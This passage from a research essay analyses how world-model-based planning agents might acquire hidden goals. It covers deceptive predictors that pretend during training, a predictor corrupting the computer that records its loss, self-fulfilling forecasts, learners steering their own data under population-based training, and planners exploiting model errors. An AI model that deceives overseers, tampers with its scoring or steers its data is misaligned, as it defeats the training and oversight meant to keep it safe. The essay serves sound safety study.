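Byrnes considers a stranger possibility, in which a predictor simulates a person in so much detail that the person suspects they are in a simulation, looks for a way out and attacks the computer. He finds the logic sound but is mildly optimistic, because a world model inside an agent does limited computation each time the planner queries it, and a capable, well-aligned agent could learn not to run detailed simulations of possible adversaries. One reader objected that simulated adversaries might appear early in training, before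 the larger system had learned to avoid them. Today's robot world models predict compact vectors a few steps ahead, which is very far from simulating a person in that detail.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also requires a pure predictor to be myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Training on recorded data discourages the non-myopic strategy, because the later answers are already fixed. But a network with low prediction error might not be a pure predictor. Hubinger and his co-authors list alternatives that could have the same training loss, including an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy and a deceptive agent that seeks power. Even so, they think predictive models present the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because the objective is so simple.

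### How a predictor might get a goal of its own

The argument that a predictor could acquire its own goal starts from the fact that nobody knows how to train directly for a world model. Engineers can only train a network to have low error on a particular task, such as predicting the second half of a video or the next latent state. Any network that does well on the task satisfies the training objective, regardless of how it works internally.

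Gradient descent favours changes that reduce the error immediately. Early in training, the network has only a crude model of the world, so the changes that help produce shallow rules linking surface features to outcomes. In the warehouse example, the world model might learn that the robot usually ends up at the lit bay. Better knowledge could replace this rule later, but if the rule already removes most of the error, replacing it would reduce the error only slightly more.

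There is some evidence that predictors can rely on knowledge that is less coherent than it looks. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested sequence predictors on games, logic puzzles and navigation. They did well on existing tests for a world model, but stricter tests revealed inconsistencies. These results support the claim about shallow rules, but they do not show that the predictors had goals.

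The argument that a world model could go from shallow rules to a goal relies on the same pressure to compress that might favour search in an actor. A detailed world model takes up a lot of space in the weights. It might take less space to store a general problem-solver that works out from its input what sort of world it is in and then predicts what will happen. The problem-solver could have almost any goal, as long as it recognised that predicting accurately would serve that goal for now. There are many possible goals but only about one world model that fits the data, so the goal-directed solutions might outnumber the harmless one.

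This reasoning draws on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2016 argument that the universal prior is malign. The universal prior is an idealised way of predicting that considers every computer program consistent with the data so far and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. One short program might simulate a simple universe and read its output from a particular place there. Intelligent beings in that universe could work out that somebody was using the output to make predictions. They could reproduce the data faithfully for as long as necessary, then change the output when an important decision depended on it. If, for example, a direct description of the data took 1,000 bits, while the simple universe and the location of its output took 700, the program that simulates the universe would get $2^{300}$ times as much weight. Nobody knows the real lengths, and the argument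 assumes unlimited computation.

A neural network performs a limited number of operations per forecast, so it cannot simulate a universe until life evolves there. Even the more modest problem-solver is at a speed disadvantage, because deriving a world model and then running it takes longer than running a stored one. It would overcome this disadvantage only if it found a faster model than gradient descent could easily produce.

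The way networks learn creates two more difficulties. Gradient descent can't go directly to the simplest solution, and would have built much of the world model into the weights before a problem-solver appeared. The problem-solver would also work from only one input at a time, whereas gradient descent uses the whole dataset, though the problem-solver might make up for this by using the knowledge already in the weights.

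But the problem-solver saves less space if that knowledge has to stay in the weights, because a network can leave out only what it can infer from its input. It might infer where the walls are from a few camera frames, but it could not infer how people usually behave in kitchens, so the weights would have to store that either way. The argument is therefore most plausible for a large model with long inputs and very varied training data, and weak for a small one that sees three frames of a robot arm.

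### What training on recorded data rewards

Even a general problem-solver might use its abilities only to predict. Byrnes argues that training on recorded data does not reward it for doing anything else. He calls processing "4th-wall-breaking" if the network is more likely to perform an operation because of the operation's anticipated effects outside the intended computation. Every computation has outside effects, such as warming the room, but these count only if they help explain why the operation happens. He compares this to a butterfly whose wingbeat might lead to a tornado three months later, where the tornado does not explain why the butterfly flapped its wings.

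Such processing earns no reward mainly because the answers already exist when the model guesses. Byrnes calls this postdiction. GPT-3, for example, learned by guessing words that people had already written, so no guess could change the correct answer. Training that scored forecasts of future events could reward self-fulfilling forecasts. So could training on stock prices, if people traded on the model's forecasts and then added the resulting prices to its data. Neither case is purely postdiction, because the model's forecasts can affect the answers.

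A fixed dataset still leaves one way to gain from outside effects, which is to corrupt the computer that calculates the score. Rowhammer is a hardware attack in which a program reads memory so intensively that nearby bits flip. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss that the training program is meant to calculate for weights $\theta$, and $F(\theta)$ the number that the computer actually records. The two differ only for weights that make the network corrupt the memory. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, applies the rules of calculus to the program as written. Each update therefore follows the slope of $f$:

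$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla f(\theta).$$

Suppose that for some small range of weights the real loss is 3, but the network corrupts the computer's memory so that the recorded loss is 0. Gradient descent may enter this range by chance, but it has no tendency to stay. A method that tried random weights and kept those with the lowest recorded loss would settle there.

Byrnes considers this only partial protection, since corrupted memory could also spoil the gradients. It is also incomplete because engineers often train several models, or save several versions of one, and keep whichever scores best. That selection is trial and error even when backpropagation produced every update, though comparing a few dozen versions is unlikely to turn up a rare exploit. Researchers could test the claim by planting a harmless bug in the scoring program and measuring how often each training method produces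 a model that exploits it.

### Does planning come free with prediction?

Replying to Byrnes's essay, Hubinger said he expected deception mainly because it is simple, not because training selects for it. A planner with its own goal might be the simplest network with low error, and it could act on that goal later even though no update had rewarded outside effects. Pretending during training also wouldn't count as "4th-wall-breaking", because it lowers the loss through the intended output.

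Byrnes finds it plausible that a robot trained by reinforcement learning to manufacture widgets could acquire a different goal. The robot may have to find substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so it needs to plan in the real world. The simplest successful network might combine that ability with a very simple goal, such as turning its camera's pixels white, and make widgets only because doing so eventually helps it reach that goal. But a predictor doesn't need to plan real-world actions, so a network without this ability could predict equally well, and Byrnes expects it to be simpler.

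Hubinger thinks planning may follow naturally from abilities that a good predictor needs anyway, such as building models and searching over strategies. Byrnes was inclined to disagree, though without much certainty.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Take two networks that are equally good at inferring the state of the world from their input. One uses the result directly to predict. The other also has $p$ bits of machinery for planning in the world and for working out that accurate prediction serves its goal, plus $g$ bits that specify the goal. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a network, the network with one particular goal is $2^{-(p+g)}$ times as likely as the direct predictor. There are at most $2^g$ goals of that length, so together they are at most

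$$2^g\cdot 2^{-(p+g)}=2^{-p}$$

times as likely. The large number of possible goals can cancel the cost of specifying one, but not the cost of planning. If planning takes 20 extra bits, the odds against a goal-directed network are about a million to one, and if it takes almost none, they are roughly even. Real training is not a lottery over programs, so these figures only illustrate the disagreement.

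A lack of knowledge about the outside world probably wouldn't do much to stop such a model from acquiring goals. Another reader pointed out that a model trained on enough text would have to learn about computer exploits to predict what security researchers write. Byrnes replied that it could learn how other algorithms affect the world, and even predict its own activations, without treating its own processing as something that affects the world. But he admitted that the separation is imperfect. Ordinary reasoning about the world has led some people who suspect it is a simulation to try to influence whoever runs it.

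He is more optimistic about probabilistic graphical models, which lay out variables and their connections explicitly, than about deep networks, where unintended calculations could go unnoticed in the middle layers. LeCun's proposed world model is a deep network.

The steps of the argument need different premises. The tests in the last column are suggestions, not existing experiments.

| Step | Premise | What could test it |
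|---|---|---|
| Shallow rules survive | A rule that explains most of the error leaves too little for better knowledge to gain | Train on data where a rule fails in a few cases, and check whether the model still relies on it late in training |
| A problem-solver replaces stored knowledge | The input reveals much of what the model needs to know | Vary the input length and the number of different environments, and look for the point where the network starts inferring their rules |
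| The problem-solver has a goal besides prediction | Planning costs almost nothing once a network predicts well | Measure how much extra training turns a pure predictor into a planner, compared with an untrained network of the same size |
| The goal affects the outputs | The network can tell when different outputs would serve the goal | Give the frozen model an artificial way to influence its surroundings, and check whether it uses it more often than chance |

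A negative result in the last test would be weak evidence about a deceptive network, which might recognise the test, but stronger evidence about a small world model that has learned nothing about computers or experiments.

### A predictor designed to have no stake in the outcome

The most developed plan for a predictor without goals is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). The plan is to develop the system's intelligence while limiting its goal-directedness and affordances.

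Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Their predictor would estimate the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Most text would enter its data as a record that somebody made a claim, and the truth of the claim would be a separate, unobserved variable. If a company writes that its drug is safe, the predictor learns that the company said so and has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. The aim is for the predictor to explain the goals expressed in human text instead of imitating them.

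Training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of using a prediction never influence which predictor comes out of training. The data stay fixed during each training run, and engineers may choose between saved versions only by measures calculated from those data. Later observations can be added to the data for a new run. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers, since training checks such forecasts only for accuracy.

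The formal definition imagines swapping futures that were equally probable given the past. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. Let $b(z)$ be the amount by which the forecast at position $z$ favours moving up. A consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

$$b(-z)=-b(z).$$

Any pull towards +10 on one side of zero therefore comes with an equal pull towards −10 on the other, so the predictor can't steer the number to +10 from every starting point. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves that target unchanged. They require the training process to have this symmetry, but not each predictor, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

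Their central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold, even with a guardrail that withholds any answer the predictor itself expects to be too harmful. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that, at any point in training,

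$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} .$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many false safety judgements that fit together. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be modest because no training signal points towards predictors of this kind. Both expectations rest on theoretical arguments, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

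Hubinger's simplicity argument challenges both. One hidden goal could produce many coordinated errors, so dangerous predictors may be more common than if every error needed a separate coincidence. A preference for simple networks could also multiply their share without any signal from consequences. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden optimiser would still have to produce the same rare pattern of errors, and that the training objective penalises those errors. For this reason, they require training to include a certain proportion of safety questions. This protects well against errors on the kinds of questions included in training, but seems much weaker against a network that errs only in very rare situations. They acknowledge that an optimiser hidden in the weights could give coherent explanations while steering only the safety-critical answers.

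Even a predictor that reached the lowest possible loss might underestimate a danger, because it would match the best conclusions available from its data and starting assumptions, and those conclusions could be wrong. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

### The planner around the model

Engineers could apply part of this plan to a planning agent's world model by training it on fixed data, keeping gradients of the explicit cost out of its weights, and choosing between saved versions by prediction error. The last rule would be easy to break, because a team that wants a better robot will be tempted to keep the version with which the robot succeeds most often. The world model would then no longer be a pure predictor, even if every gradient had come from prediction error.

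LawZero limits its safety case to the predictor and excludes larger agents built on top of it. Byrnes writes that even proving the world model would do nothing dangerous by itself would be "an infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole agent was safe.

In the comments on his 2023 critique of LeCun's design, he classes a planner hidden in the world model among the "more exotic" failures, which he thinks engineers can effectively mitigate. His main concern is the planner that engineers build on purpose. The agent could carry out a plan that harms people even when the world model, critic and planner all work as intended.

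## What changes when the agent's own behaviour or reward shapes the world model?

A robot that keeps learning after deployment affects its own training data, unlike the pure predictor in the previous section, which learned from a fixed record. The world model's predictions determine which plan has the lowest predicted cost, the robot follows that plan, and the results become training data for the next version of the model.

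### Where the gradient stops

Let $D(\phi)$ be the data that the robot collects when it plans with a world model whose weights are $\phi$, and let $L(\phi,D)$ be the model's average prediction error on those data. A change in the weights affects the error in two ways:

$$\frac{dL}{d\phi}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\,\frac{dD}{d\phi}.$$

The first term is the effect of making the forecasts fit the data, and the second is the effect of making the robot collect data that fit the forecasts. Ordinary training calculates only the first term, because it treats stored transitions as constants and cannot backpropagate through a real warehouse.

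| Step in the loop | What passes through it |
|---|---|
| Predictions to plan | At most a gradient that adjusts the proposed actions, not the weights |
| Plan to real outcome | No gradient |
| Outcome to stored data | No gradient |
| Stored data to new weights | The gradient of the prediction error |
| New weights to the deployed version | Selection, if engineers compare several versions |

Selecting among versions of the world model can affect steps in the loop that gradient training does not. If engineers judge each version by its performance in deployment, they are judging both its forecasts and the data it caused the robot to collect. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), divides a similar loop into six stages and warns that an error at any stage can lead to an unsafe decision and then persist through later updates.

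### Predictions that make themselves true

LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prediction as one that becomes more likely to come true because somebody made it. It also lists discussions of the idea, including Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019).

Suppose a warehouse robot first forecasts the probability that a worker at a crossing will step out, and then plans its own move. It brakes if the forecast is above 50% and otherwise drives on. Workers step out 70% of the time when the robot brakes and 5% of the time when it drives on. Forecasts of 70% and 5% would therefore both match the data they produce, because the first makes the robot brake and the second makes it drive on.

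However, the second model has the lower loss, averaging 0.20 nats against 0.61 for the first, because workers who nearly always wait are easier to predict. Gradient descent does not push the first model toward the second, because the gradient it calculates is zero at both. But an engineer who deploys each model for a week and keeps the one with the smaller error will choose the second, and with it the robot that doesn't brake.

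*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses the same fact in a proof. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Even if every forecast would come true once made, some would score strictly higher than others, so a forecaster who maximises the score has a reason to prefer those.

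A predictor's way of reasoning might also lead it to a self-fulfilling forecast. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor that knows of a forecasting system whose predictions always seem to come true. If the predictor keeps revising its own forecast until the result looks plausible, it can settle on a self-fulfilling one, whether or not it knows that it is that forecasting system. This is less of a concern for a world model that computes each forecast in a single pass, because it has little room for repeated revision.

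World models usually receive the action as an input, which gives some protection. The model can learn both probabilities for the crossing, 70% if the robot brakes and 5% if it drives on, and neither depends on which action the robot then chooses. The protection fails if people see the forecast itself, if a separate module predicts people's movements before the planner chooses, or if the robot tries one of the actions so rarely that the model has almost no data on it.

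### When learners steered their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners exploit such loops. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and they suspected that changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

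They built two very simple tests. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of 0, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both is best at any single step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other will have no variation at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's variance, $\sigma^2$, from the expected error at the next step. Steering the data this way therefore lowers the long-run loss if $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25.

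In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step, so constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0. The agent is trained only on its current reward, so it passes the test if it acts short-sightedly and defects.

Learners passed both tests almost every time with gradient-based training alone. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT) without changing the loss or the reward. PBT is a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and then randomly varies the settings. The copies include the learners' weights, so PBT can select a learner whose predictions happened to improve its own later data. Failures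 were more frequent with larger populations, which are more likely to contain such a learner, and with shorter intervals, which give PBT more chances to copy it.

PBT caused failures even when it compared the learners after every step, so looking further ahead could not be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that correlations in the data also mattered, and tested this using Q-learning with no population and no weight on future rewards. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still cooperated most of the time. An agent that keeps repeating its last move mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. Its averages therefore overstate the immediate value of cooperating. The effect needed a special starting point, without which every run ended in defection.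 But it shows that an agent can learn to exploit the loop without a gradient through the world and without selection. Critics in planning agents also learn from data shaped by the agent's own behaviour.

In a third experiment, a simulated news recommender raised users' interest in whatever it showed them, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. When PBT selected for accuracy among 20 recommenders, accuracy rose sooner, the user base and users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained with PBT caused more shift than those trained without it when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues had built some shift into the simulation, so the result concerns how much selection adds to it and is only weak evidence of how large the effect would be on real readers.

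Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any steering it does. This reduced failures in the simple tests to nearly the level without PBT, but it did not work for the recommender.

A company could unintentionally run something close to PBT, for example by scoring each robot's world model on that robot's own data every week and copying the best one to the rest of the fleet. A world model that predicted high costs wherever its forecasts were poor would score well, because the planner would keep the robot in places that are easy to predict. This kind of steering is much easier to arrive at by chance than the memory attack in the previous section. But a single choice among five versions would be far weaker selection than repeated copying among hundreds of learners.

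### Traps for an agent that learns from its own actions

An agent can also get stuck in this loop when nothing selects for steering. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study agents whose models are misspecified, meaning that no setting of the parameters matches the real world. Let $Q(\cdot|a)$ be the true probabilities of the consequences of action $a$, and $Q_\theta(\cdot|a)$ the probabilities according to a model with parameters $\theta$. An agent that takes actions in proportions $\pi(a)$ ends up, after enough data, with a model from the set

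$$\Theta^*(\pi)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot|a)\,\Vert\,Q_\theta(\cdot|a)\big).$$

The agent then takes the action that is best according to its model. An action is an equilibrium if it is still best according to the model that best fits the data the action produces.

The two general theorems in the paper come from the economists Esponda and Pouzo. The first gives a procedure for finding every action that could persist. It starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that no belief learnable from the remaining actions could justify. The second theorem is that, with probability one, every action the agent settles on or keeps returning to survives this procedure. This holds if the agent learns by Bayes' rule in an unchanging environment, its choices become optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models.

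In an invented example, a robot can take a short route that costs 4 or a long one that costs 5, and each slip adds 10. It slips on 30% of short trips and 5% of long ones, so the true average costs are 7 and 5.5. But its world model has only one slip rate for all floors. After many short trips, the model estimates that rate at 30% and predicts costs of 7 and 8. If the robot tries the long route for a while, the estimate falls for both routes, so the short one still looks cheaper by 1. No mixture of trips can change this preference, and more data makes the robot more certain of a wrong model.

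If engineers give the model a separate slip rate for each route, the model is no longer misspecified. The robot may still keep to the short route if it starts by believing that the long one is slippery, because it never collects evidence to the contrary. But one period of exploration would now correct that belief. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend designing the set of beliefs an agent can hold instead of relying on rewards and penalties alone.

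All of this can happen without the world model having a goal. In the theorems, the model's parameters minimise only the mismatch with the data, and the utility function is used only when the agent chooses an action. A world model that is a pure predictor at every update can therefore contribute to a stable failure of the whole agent. An observer might conclude that the robot prefers slippery floors, although its explicit cost penalises every slip.

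Xu and colleagues mainly apply the theory to flattery, made-up facts and deception in language models, and call these failures "structural necessities". That conclusion depends on treating a language model as an agent that fits a model and optimises against it. A planning agent does both, so the framework suits it better, though a neural network trained for a limited time may not satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

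### Models that learn from reward

In some planning agents, the task also shapes the world model through the gradient. MuZero's model does not have to predict what the next board or image will look like. During training it runs forward several steps, and the loss adds up its errors about three things the tree search needs, the reward $r$, the value $v$ and the move probabilities $p$:

$$L=\sum_k\big(\ell^{\,r}_k+\ell^{\,v}_k+\ell^{\,p}_k\big).$$

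TD-MPC2 adds a term for predicting the next latent state, but errors about reward and value train its dynamics too.

Training does not encourage a model of this kind to keep information that does not help it predict these quantities. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. For example, if workers behind the shelves never affected a robot's reward during training, its latent state may not represent them. A new term in the explicit cost for coming too close to people would then lack the information it needs. Losing information can also make the model misspecified. If the latent state leaves out the floor surface, the model has to use one slip rate everywhere.

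Learning to predict reward does not make a model seek it, because the reward and value losses fall when predictions match what happened, whether the rewards were high or low. This reasoning does not cover MuZero's move probabilities, which form an actor that copies the search. Gradients from this actor also update the dynamics model.

Training the world model to lower the explicit cost would be worse. Suppose the recorded cost of a situation is $c$, the model predicts $\hat c$, and the loss combines accuracy with a small reward for predicting low costs:

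$$w(\hat c-c)^2+\lambda\hat c .$$

Here $w$ is the amount of recorded data for the situation. The loss is lowest at $\hat c=c-\lambda/(2w)$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the prediction is 0.1 too low where $w=1$ and 2 too low where $w=0.05$. The model underestimates cost most where it has the least data, so the planner will favour plans that lead to those situations. The next section covers plans that exploit such errors.

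LeCun does not call for training the parts to adapt to one another. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* nevertheless expected some phase of such training, because the configurator has to learn to adjust the world model, the cost and the actor, and could hardly do so if all three were interchangeable black boxes. A reader had argued for interchangeable modules of that kind.

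### One network for forecasts and actions

Some robot models combine the world model and the actor. Wang and colleagues describe hybrid world-action models, which predict future states and actions together or share weights with a policy. In a simple version, recorded demonstrations train both outputs:

$$L(\theta)=\ell(\hat s',s')+\lambda\,\ell(\hat a,a).$$

The second term is behaviour cloning, so this network could learn to follow the lamp just as a cloned actor could. Its output would drive the motors directly, and no separate planner would compare that action with the alternatives unless engineers added one.

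The forecast also stops being an independent check. A lamp-following network may correctly predict that it will take the parcel to the lit bay, or it may predict a successful delivery because most of its demonstrations ended in one. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data can make both outputs fail for the same reason. Further training on task success would send a reward gradient into the shared weights, changing how the network forecasts as well as how it acts.

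### A causal test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. This definition gives a test, based on interventions, for which of these systems steer the world, something we can't tell from the names of their modules.

The main example is a mouse choosing between two squares on slippery ice. It has a 75% chance of moving in the direction it chooses, and the cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, so choosing right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it chooses left instead. The mouse would stop adapting if its choice had no effect on where it ended up. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would be the same size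 if the pipe were wider.

A system may count as an agent only if we include the process that made it. A thermostat won't change if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, but that the policy and its training process together are one.

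A predictor can easily count as an agent under the test. Kenton and colleagues classify a critic as an agent whose goal is to match the real reward, and by the same reasoning a world model with its training process is an agent whose goal is accuracy. For safety, it is more useful to know whether the model's forecasts respond to their effects on the world. Experimenters could check this by reversing the rule in the first of Krueger and colleagues' simple tests, so that a prediction above 0.5 increased the variation in the other number. A model trained with plain gradient descent should still predict 0. With PBT, the high predictions should disappear, because they would no longer make the other number easier to predict.

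| World model | What should happen if its outputs affected the world differently |
|---|---|
| Frozen | The same input still gives the same output |
| Learning online from prediction error | Forecasts follow the new data, but the gradient does not favour forecasts for their effect on later data |
| Learning online, with versions selected by error on their own data | The surviving forecasts change to exploit the new effect |
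| Trained jointly with an actor on reward | Actions, and the shared features behind them, change to whatever now earns reward |

Two of these answers need a qualification. A frozen network with a long input might detect the new effect from recent events and adapt through its activations, as the transformers in the previous section adapted to new examples. An online learner can also pick up the correlations that led Q-learning to cooperate.

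Testing one module at a time can also mislead. In a simple actor-critic system, the actor follows the critic and responds to changes in the environment only through it. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram treating the critic as the sole agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the environment or the reward, even though the actor and critic together influence both in pursuit of reward. Auditors of a planning agent could make the same mistake if they stop after finding that the world model only predicts and the actor only copies.

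*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method finds an agent in one description of a system and none in another, depending on whether the modeller adds variables for the mechanisms. It also favours a continuous measure over a yes-or-no verdict. Kenton and colleagues themselves accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. Comparing a system's behaviour before and after a specific intervention avoids much of this difficulty, because the result doesn't depend on calling anything an agent.

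### What freezing and gradient blocking leave in place

Engineers can block a gradient by telling the training program to treat a value as a constant. Blocking gradients from the explicit cost, reward and actor to the world model removes the optimism in the example above, along with any direct pressure on the model to discard facts that don't matter for the task. The model's data still come from the agent's behaviour, so the robot with one slip rate stays on the short route. Selection also still affects the model, because it needs no gradient. In a world-action model, blocking is possible only if the forecasting part has some weights of its own.

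A rule like LawZero's would solve the selection problem fairly easily if engineers scored all versions of the model on one set of recordings that no version had influenced. A model would then gain nothing from making workers or its surroundings easier to predict during its own deployment. The recordings have to cover more than the situations that the current robots tend to choose, or the scoring will reward the same narrow knowledge.

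Freezing the world model after deployment stops new data or further selection from changing its weights. But the model keeps whatever it learned earlier, including errors from data that a previous version of the agent collected, and it cannot be corrected when the warehouse changes.

A frozen model can still help the agent manipulate people. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommenders safer by having them maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than users' actual clicks, so that they would gain nothing by changing users' opinions. But a model fitted to past users has already learned how people's clicks respond to what they see, so the recommender still adapts to how it can influence people. A robot's world model might likewise have learned that workers jump aside when the robot speeds up. Even if the model's weights were frozen and its training involved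 no reward, the planner would still speed up if that lowered the explicit cost.

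## What does the explicit cost measure when it is applied to learned predictions?

In the last example, the world model correctly predicted that workers would jump aside when the robot sped up. But learned predictions are often wrong, and so are the critic's estimates. Because the planner minimises a learned estimate of the explicit cost, these errors can make the agent's effective objective differ from the cost itself, even if no part of the agent has a goal.

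### True cost, model error and critic error

For a plan $a$, let $\hat s_t$ be the states that the world model predicts, $s_t$ the states that would really follow, and $V^*$ the explicit cost that would really build up after the horizon. If $J(a)$ is the plan's true cost, the planner's score is

$$\hat J(a)=J(a)+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c(\hat s_t)-c(s_t)\big]+V^*(\hat s_T)-V^*(s_T)}_{\text{model error}}+\underbrace{V(\hat s_T)-V^*(\hat s_T)}_{\text{critic error}} .$$

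A negative error makes a plan's predicted cost lower than its true cost. Errors that average to zero over all plans average below zero for the plan the planner picks, because a plan with a very low predicted cost is more likely to have a negative error. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

Suppose the best plan costs 8 and the planner scores it correctly. All the other candidates cost 10. Each of their scores is right 98% of the time, 4 too low 1% of the time and 4 too high 1% of the time, independently of the others. If even one of these scores is too low, that plan gets a 6 and beats the best plan's 8.

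| Other candidates | Chance of picking a worse plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Its average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 300 | 95% | 6.1 | 9.9 |

In the example, as the planner considers more candidates, the plan it chooses has a lower predicted cost but a worse actual outcome. The example ignores the benefit that a larger set of candidates may contain better plans. It also treats errors as independent, although similar plans lead to similar predictions and tend to share their errors. Once CEM finds a plan whose predicted cost is too low, it could therefore concentrate its samples around that plan.

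A world model's prediction errors change the effective objective when they follow a pattern. Suppose the model underestimates the cost of any corridor where it has little data. The robot takes a detour through corridor B, the new data correct the forecast for B, and the robot switches to corridor C. An observer might conclude that the robot likes to explore, although its cost function has no curiosity term. The cost function stays the same throughout, but the effective objective changes with each model update. If engineers froze the model, the robot would keep using corridor B.

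Byrnes's reply to LeCun describes the same problem in the critic. An agent that can invent new technology has a very wide range of plans to choose from, and if the critic gives some strange plan an abnormally low cost, the search will tend to find it. The low cost alone doesn't show whether the plan is very good or exploits an error in the critic.

An early example involved a trained policy instead of a planner. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller inside a learned simulator of a *Doom* level where monsters throw fireballs. The controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, but the same movements did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator harder to exploit by raising its temperature, a setting that makes its predictions more random.

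### New goals in a familiar environment

*AnyGoal* measured how well planners cope with a fairly mild departure from the training data. The world models learned from recordings of one task, and the planner then received a different goal in the same environment. Statistical checks confirmed that every position, angle and action was familiar by itself and only the combinations were unusual. In the PushT recordings, for instance, an agent far from the T-shaped block usually moves towards it. A new task, Avoid-T, requires the agent to stay away from the block, using only ordinary movement.

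The planner was CEM, and its cost was the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal. People wrote that formula, but if the states are latent, training determines which situations count as close. The table compares a predictor that received the true positions and angles against three models that learn from camera images.

| World model | Prediction error on Avoid-T relative to PushT | Success on PushT | Success on Avoid-T |
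|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 1.14 times | 74% | 11% |
| LeWorldModel | 1.42 times | 85% | 27% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 1.59 times | 85% | 85% |
| Predictor given the true state | 1.19 times | 93% | 100% |

Average prediction error poorly predicts planning success in these results. The Sensorimotor World Model had the largest relative increase in error but planned as well as before, while DINO-WM's success collapsed after an increase of only 14%. The predictor given the true state succeeded every time, so the recordings evidently contained enough information about ordinary movement. The failures of the other two models probably come more from their latent states than from the recordings.

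Tasks that require precise contact with objects were difficult even with the true state. The same predictor's success fell from 74% to 17% when the agent had to extract a peg instead of inserting it. But some new goals were easier than the old ones. On one variant of a cube task, DINO-WM's success rose from 60% to 89%.

In TwoRoom, where only the agent's position changes, three of the five image-based models planned worse for the new goal, although their predictions over the full planning horizon had improved. DriftWorld, which generates images, dropped from 90% to 73% success even though its prediction error fell to 1% of its previous level. *AnyGoal* suggests that a learned latent space may distort the differences that matter for a task, but this cannot fully explain the results because DriftWorld's planner compares images directly.

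As in the warehouse example, a world model may also partly ignore the actions it receives. Recordings show what happens when an expert with policy $\pi$ chooses the actions, so on average they contain

$$T^{\pi}(s'|s)=\int T(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)\,da,$$

where $T$ gives the true probabilities of the next state. If the expert nearly always does the same thing in state $s$, a model can fit the recordings by learning $T^{\pi}$, which does not depend on the action. To look for this, the researchers held the state fixed, supplied different actions and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal representations changed. They changed less in regions where the expert's goal had constrained its behaviour most.

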